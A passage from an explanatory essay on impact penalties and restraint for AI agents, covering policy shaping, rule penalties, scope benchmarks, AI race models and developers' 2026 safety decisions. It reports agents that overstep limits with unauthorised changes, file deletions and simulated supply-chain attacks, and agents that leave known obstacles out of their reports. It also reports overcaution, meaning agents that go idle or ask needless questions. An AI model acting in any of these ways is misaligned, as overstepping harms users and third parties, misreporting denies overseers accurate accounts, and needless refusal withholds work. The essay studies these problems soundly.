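Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, test-time policy shaping, needs no retraining. It takes the agent that trained on points alone and mixes its choices with those of a classifier that prefers actions free of a particular harm:

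probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The table gives points as a percentage of those available. Power and violations are scaled so that a player choosing at random scores 100 on both. The "oracle" uses the benchmark's own labels to avoid harm and ignores points.

| Agent | Points | Power | Violations | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 163.7 | 162.1 | 0% |
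| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 7% |
| Shaped, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 103.1 | 106.0 | 35% |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96.4 | 100.1 | 47% |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 87.9 | 94.7 | 60% |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 56% |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 60% |

All of the restrained agents lost some points. The agent with the artificial conscience lost the least, 7%, while its power and violations fell by about 35%. Since a random player already earns 12 points, that loss was 11% of what training had added.

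Mujtaba and colleagues note that some scenes in these games require a violation before the player can progress or unlock an achievement, so even an optimal agent would have to give up points to avoid violations.

The shaped agent at α = 0.2 was about as restrained as the agent with the conscience but lost five times as many points. Much of that loss seems to have little to do with restraint. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents towards power and violations, and at α = 0.2 these agents earned 19.3 points, almost exactly as many as the agents steered the other way. The steering was supposed to raise their power and violation scores, but these were 108.8 and 107.8, both far below the unsteered agent's.

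Mixing in a second set of probabilities therefore seems to disrupt the trained policy, whichever way it shifts the agent's choices. An agent that plays worse may have fewer chances to gain power or do harm. The conscience result is better evidence that an agent can be restrained without playing much worse, because that agent still played well. But it is an average over ten very different games. For the agent trained on points alone, the standard deviation of each kind of power across games was about as large as its average.

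Mujtaba and colleagues also had LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, play the games without training it on them. It earned 12.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 12.4 with a prompt to be a good and moral person, while its violations fell from 103.6 to 97.0. Both versions played about as well as a random player, so the score had almost no room to fall. The moral prompt also left out the list of achievements to aim for, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model can pursue a goal within limits.

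In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) report that an AUP-style penalty substantially reduced violations in these games while preserving reward. The penalty used overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities.

### Penalising broken rules

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained language-model agents with a penalty on individual steps. Li and Shi had in mind agents that make phone calls for customers and shouldn't call outside business hours or skip a security check, even if doing so gets a successful result. The penalty covers violations of specific rules, not impact or power, so an agent could gain a great deal of power without breaking any of the rules.

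The method builds on a common way of training language models, in which the model attempts the same task several times. Training makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing.

Li and Shi keep the reward for the outcome and add a program that checks each step. The program subtracts a penalty, λ, when a step breaks a rule and adds a credit, β, when it does something the rules require. They also show the model a few scripted examples of correct behaviour at the start, and phase out the penalties and credits once the model follows the rules reliably.

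#### The inaction trap

Suppose an agent fails a task four times and breaks a rule in two of those attempts, with a penalty of 1 each time. The four scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.5. The two attempts that followed the rule scored above average, so the agent learns to follow it. But an attempt in which the agent did nothing would also have scored 0, and training would have reinforced it just as strongly. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

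In one theorem-proving experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Training the model only on a penalty for steps that caused errors reduced its success rate to essentially zero on all three random seeds. Adding a credit for progress to the penalty prevented this collapse on one seed, but the success rate on the other two was still near zero. With each of three other training signals, none of which included a penalty, the model kept proving theorems on every seed.

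An agent trained with an impact penalty normally also gets a reward for doing its task. But if the task is so hard that every attempt fails, the agent learns only from the penalty and can end up idle, like the simulated robots that learned to touch nothing.

#### The full method

Li and Shi tested the full method on different tasks, in system administration and customer service. The rules included checking a precondition before acting, not repeating a request that was just refused, and reading a file before changing it. Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, nearly every episode was free of violations and success stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took roughly as many actions as before, so they hadn't become passive.

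They also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real commands on a computer. Here the penalty covered destructive commands, such as ones that delete a database. The figures are averages over five seeds for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Outcome reward alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

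The success rate of 9.7% is a fifth lower than 12.2%, but Li and Shi describe the two as equal because the difference is smaller than one standard deviation. The model was too weak to solve most of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty left performance unchanged or substantially reduced it.

The agent did perform worse on τ-bench, a benchmark in which it handles requests from airline customers. With general rules, such as confirming before a risky action, the agent stopped acting within a few rounds of training, because the easiest way to follow the rules was never to take the actions they covered. Rules based on the airline's policies, such as not changing a basic-economy booking, did not cause this, but the agent's training reward still reached only 0.35, compared with 0.50 for an agent trained on the outcome alone.

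This is a warning for impact penalties, which are general by design.

Another experiment is relevant to whether a model could estimate the penalty. Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. The model caught every violation, and only about 6% of its reports were false alarms. But agents trained on these judgements averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never succeeded, compared with 0.38 violations and a 33% success rate for agents trained with the program. That 33% has a standard deviation of 47 points over three seeds, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. An AUP penalty for a language-model agent would probably require much harder judgements than these.

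Li and Shi's results come from a preprint by a company that makes language-model agents, with a university co-author. According to its acknowledgements, a coding agent planned the work, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the authors directed and reviewed it. Independent replication would therefore be especially valuable.

### What it costs to stay within scope

Developers can also restrain a language-model agent by telling it what it may do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how this affects performance on short office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's complaint sends the reply but also adds an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket. Across 11 models and 201 tasks, the agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%.

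The researchers then tried two additional instructions in the agent's prompt on 115 of the tasks. The first was to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. The second was to list all intended changes before making them.

The published goal rates make the loss in main-task performance look smaller than it is. In 45 of the 115 tasks, the request is ambiguous and the right response is to ask a question, so the benchmark counts the goal as reached whatever the agent does. The last two columns exclude those tasks.

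| Model | Added instruction | Runs with an unauthorised change | Goal reached, all tasks | Goals reached on the 70 clear tasks | Cost on clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18.3% | 95.7% | 65 | |
| | Ask first | 5.2% | 79.1% | 46 | 29% |
| | List changes | 13.0% | 91.3% | 60 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 25.2% | 93.9% | 63 | |
| | Ask first | 12.2% | 80.0% | 47 | 25% |
| | List changes | 20.0% | 87.0% | 55 | 13% |
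| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None | 24.3% | 97.4% | 67 | |
| | Ask first | 7.0% | 84.3% | 52 | 22% |
| | List changes | 13.0% | 95.7% | 65 | 3% |

Asking first cut the number of runs with an unauthorised change by more than half, but the agents finished about a quarter fewer of the clear tasks. Listing the changes reduced task completion less, but it also prevented fewer runs with an unauthorised change, and that reduction was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

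Asking first probably reduces task completion less in practice than it did in these tests, where nobody answered the agents' questions. If a user replied "yes", the agent would often finish the task after a short delay.

The models don't show a simple trade-off between reaching the goal and avoiding unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal about equally often on the full set of tasks, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. There is some sign that extreme caution makes a model worse at its task, since Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes but also asked the most unnecessary questions and reached the goal on the fewest clear tasks.

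How often coding agents go beyond a request depends heavily on how developers set them up. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests and recorded actions that went beyond them, such as deleting unrelated files. The rate was between 0.2% and 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and between 5.4% and 27.7% for more permissive products. Removing the statement of limits from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers the same benchmark. These rates don't show how many tasks the more cautious agents left unfinished. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, which counts a run as a success only if the agent does the right thing and nothing more.

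At the other extreme, an agent can solve each of ScopeBench's 30 security tasks only by breaking the stated limits, so an obedient agent always fails, as in the off-switch level of the earlier grid worlds. The eight models stayed within the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. More capable models weren't always less obedient. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 percentage points more of the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without limits, and obeyed the limits 35.6 points more often when they were set. Caldwell and colleagues designed the tasks to test whether agents obey, so the results don't show how much obedience reduces performance when a permitted route exists.

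Caution could hurt an agent's performance much more on long tasks than on office tasks, where each run had at most 16 steps. Suppose a cautious agent has a 2% chance at each step of stopping unnecessarily, and nobody is there to tell it to continue. It would reach the end of 72% of 16-step tasks but only 13% of 100-step tasks.

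## Whether a performance cost keeps developers from using the penalty

An impact penalty restrains agents only if developers use it. The pessimistic argument is that an agent with a penalty does somewhat worse than a rival's agent without one, customers prefer the better agent, and developers therefore weaken the penalty or drop it. Even a small loss can have this effect if it exceeds the gap between competitors. If one developer's agent finishes 92% of its tasks and a rival's finishes 90%, a penalty that lowers the first agent's rate by 3 points puts it behind.

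Turner has made this argument himself. He once asked other researchers why they doubted that impact measures would help, and on his website, turntrout, he listed the reasons he could think of in five minutes. He agreed with some and found the rest reasonable. One was that competition and social pressure encourage people to cut corners on safety measures, especially those that add computation, implementation time or training time. Another was that if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to give it the right goals, the first person to make the penalty too weak or discard it "ends the game", so it wouldn't be enough for most developers to keep it. In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues gave the milder warning that developers may have an incentive to "cut corners" on safety for a competitive advantage where AUP reduces performance on the main task.

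### Lost reward, extra computation and delay

Kokotajlo separates several costs that this argument runs together. Lost reward makes a system less performance-competitive. A system is cost-competitive if it is cheap to build and run compared with its rivals, and date-competitive if it is ready as soon as they are, or not much later. He describes three futures in which these matter to different degrees:

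- One AI project improves its own system so quickly that it gains a decisive advantage. A rival system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.
- AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. Price and quality decide which designs spread, and being early hardly matters.
- A few powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade. The quality of their AI advisers matters most, and price matters much less.

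Kokotajlo thought impact penalties were cost-competitive and fairly date-competitive. He expected penalised systems to perform well enough in the gradual takeover but very badly in the conflict, because an adviser to a world leader must have an impact to be useful. Turner's list includes a related worry, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that people may need AI to help them manage a rapidly changing world, and it isn't clear what "low impact" would mean for such a helper.

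Kokotajlo called his ratings "hot takes", but some measurements are available from SafeLife. In the default run, exploration, the encoder and the auxiliary values took up 1.1 million of the AUP agent's 5 million training steps, or 22%. Turner and colleagues still describe the overhead as minimal, because the AUP agent reached PPO's final reward as soon as PPO did on append-still-easy and append-spawn.

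Turner and colleagues report that AUP needed 25% more steps than PPO to reach the same level on append-still-easy. It also used a third more GPU time over the whole run. They warn that training the auxiliary networks separately may take a lot of computation, and suggest learning the auxiliary values from the agent's experience as it trains on its task. That could remove most of the delay.

These figures also leave out the search for a suitable λ. Turner counted training time as a drawback because he assumed that developers would start with a strict penalty and relax it slowly. If they train a new SafeLife agent at each of four strengths and reuse the encoder and auxiliary network, they need 1.1 + 4 × 3.9 = 16.7 million steps, more than three times as many as a single unpenalised run. Training all four agents at once would save time but not computation, and would defeat the purpose of starting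 with the strictest penalty.

For language-model agents, the computation needed to estimate attainable utility could deter developers more than lost reward. A developer might reject a penalty for that reason even if the penalty didn't affect task performance.

### Models of the race

Researchers have also turned the corner-cutting argument into mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), is an early one, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Safety precautions slow a developer down, and the developer with the highest score wins the race. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. With n developers who are equally likely to win, each can expect

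payoff = expected safety × (1/n + (n − 1)/n × (1 − e))

The parameter e sets how much worse a rival's win is for a developer than its own. At e = 0, a developer values a rival's safe win as much as its own, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. At e = 1, a rival's win is worth nothing to it. A loss of performance therefore matters more to developers who badly want to beat each other.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a University of Chicago study, models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that AGI could cause a catastrophe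 that would harm every firm, whichever one caused it. In the model, if more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. The winner expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A firm that stays out while a rival wins at the same risk expects −90. Each firm would therefore rather win than let a rival win, even though they would all be better off if nobody built AGI.

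According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the study's three researchers work, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off, including the one that committed. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer.

Developers would find it hard to commit credibly to an impact penalty, because they could lower λ inside a private training run without anyone outside noticing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold. If the risk of disaster is high, the firms don't race forever, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A hidden λ would probably make it harder for developers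 to keep using the penalty in a similar way.

These models all assume a trade-off between safety and speed, so they aren't evidence that an impact penalty reduces performance. In the Chicago model, any resources a firm uses for safety are unavailable for speed. If a penalty barely reduced performance, as with AUP on some SafeLife tasks, a developer would have little to gain by dropping it.

### What developers did in 2026

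Two decisions by AI companies in 2026 give indirect evidence of how developers treat costly safety measures. Neither involved an impact penalty.

#### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company narrowed this commitment in February. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has kept some commitments for cases where it can be confident that other developers are following the recommendations too.

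Anthropic's reasoning is close to the corner-cutting argument. The company argues that if one developer paused and others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this hasn't happened yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

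Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blames slow government action and tests that couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also thought that some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to implement alone. That difficulty had little to do with lost performance.

The announcement also gives some evidence against the claim that even a small drawback stops developers from adopting a safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for its rivals. It says the safeguards came at "reasonable costs" and that it plans to maintain or improve them. Anthropic kept these safeguards but withdrew a promise that might have halted its work indefinitely. This suggests that the size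 of the drawback matters, although the evidence is Anthropic's own account, which gives no figures.

The case also shows how weak a voluntary promise can be. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. A company that promised to use an impact penalty could do the same.

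#### OpenAI's shelved model

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done. Jain also said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (Digital Trends) reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. OpenAI seems to have made the model more persistent but less restrained, whereas a developer who uses an impact penalty risks the opposite.

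OpenAI held the model back despite fierce competition with Anthropic, which counts against the claim that developers always put performance first. But in Kokotajlo's terms, OpenAI accepted a delay, and there is no sign that it accepted a permanently weaker product. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was already available, and a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims better results on demanding tasks with less output. The company was also under scrutiny after several security incidents, so the decision doesn't show what it would have done without that scrutiny.

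According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and poor reporting was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

Developers can also restrain an agent without changing its reward. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems this autumn and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If developers never adopt impact penalties, it may be because they found such controls easier to implement or more reliable, not because the penalties reduced performance.

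### Whether restraint makes a better product

One reply to the corner-cutting argument is that an agent that exceeds its scope is a worse product. If a customer asks for one email and the agent also alters a support ticket, the customer has to undo the change. Developers would then have a commercial reason to restrain their agents.

OpenAI already advertises restraint in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, where it tells customers they can delegate tasks with greater confidence. It also describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did in the test. OpenAI also presents GPT-6 Astra as the more capable model, so by its own figures capability and restraint improved together.

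But in other tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A good score on one test doesn't guarantee restraint elsewhere, and customers can reward restraint only if they can measure it.

How much customers should want restraint depends on how much harm an overstep does. In the office-task experiment described earlier, GPT-5.4 finished 19 fewer tasks when told to ask first, but made unauthorised changes in 15 fewer runs. That instruction was worthwhile if an average unauthorised change did more than 1.3 times as much harm as a finished task did good. When told to list its changes, the model finished 5 fewer tasks and made unauthorised changes in 6 fewer runs, so the threshold for that instruction was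 about 0.8. The harm from a deleted database would easily exceed either threshold, but the harm from an unnecessary comment on a ticket might not.

This calculation works only if the customer bears the damage. If the factory robot clears away a neighbouring firm's benches to make more widgets, its owner may be happy with the result. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against an agent that quietly gains power without spoiling their work, which is the danger that impact penalties are partly meant to prevent.

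*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes both sides of the argument in one model. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips safety precautions works s times as fast, but if it is found out, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. Against a careful rival, a careful team gets half the market and a careless one gets s/(s + 1), unless it is found out. Leaving aside the direct cost of the precautions, the risk of disaster and any prize for finishing first, carelessness pays only if the chance of being found out is below

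(s − 1) ÷ 2s

If skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster, a 17% chance of exposure is enough to deter it, and the chance needed falls to 4.5% if the team gains only 10%. By this reasoning, competing developers could keep using a penalty that slightly reduces performance, even if customers rarely discovered who had dropped it.

The best evidence on whether customers prefer a penalised model would come from selling the same model with and without the penalty and recording which version customers kept, what they paid and how much time they spent undoing unwanted changes. The comparison would also have to count harm to people other than the customer. If customers preferred the penalised version only when overstepping hurt them directly, the market would support some restraint, but other people would still need rules or liability to protect them.
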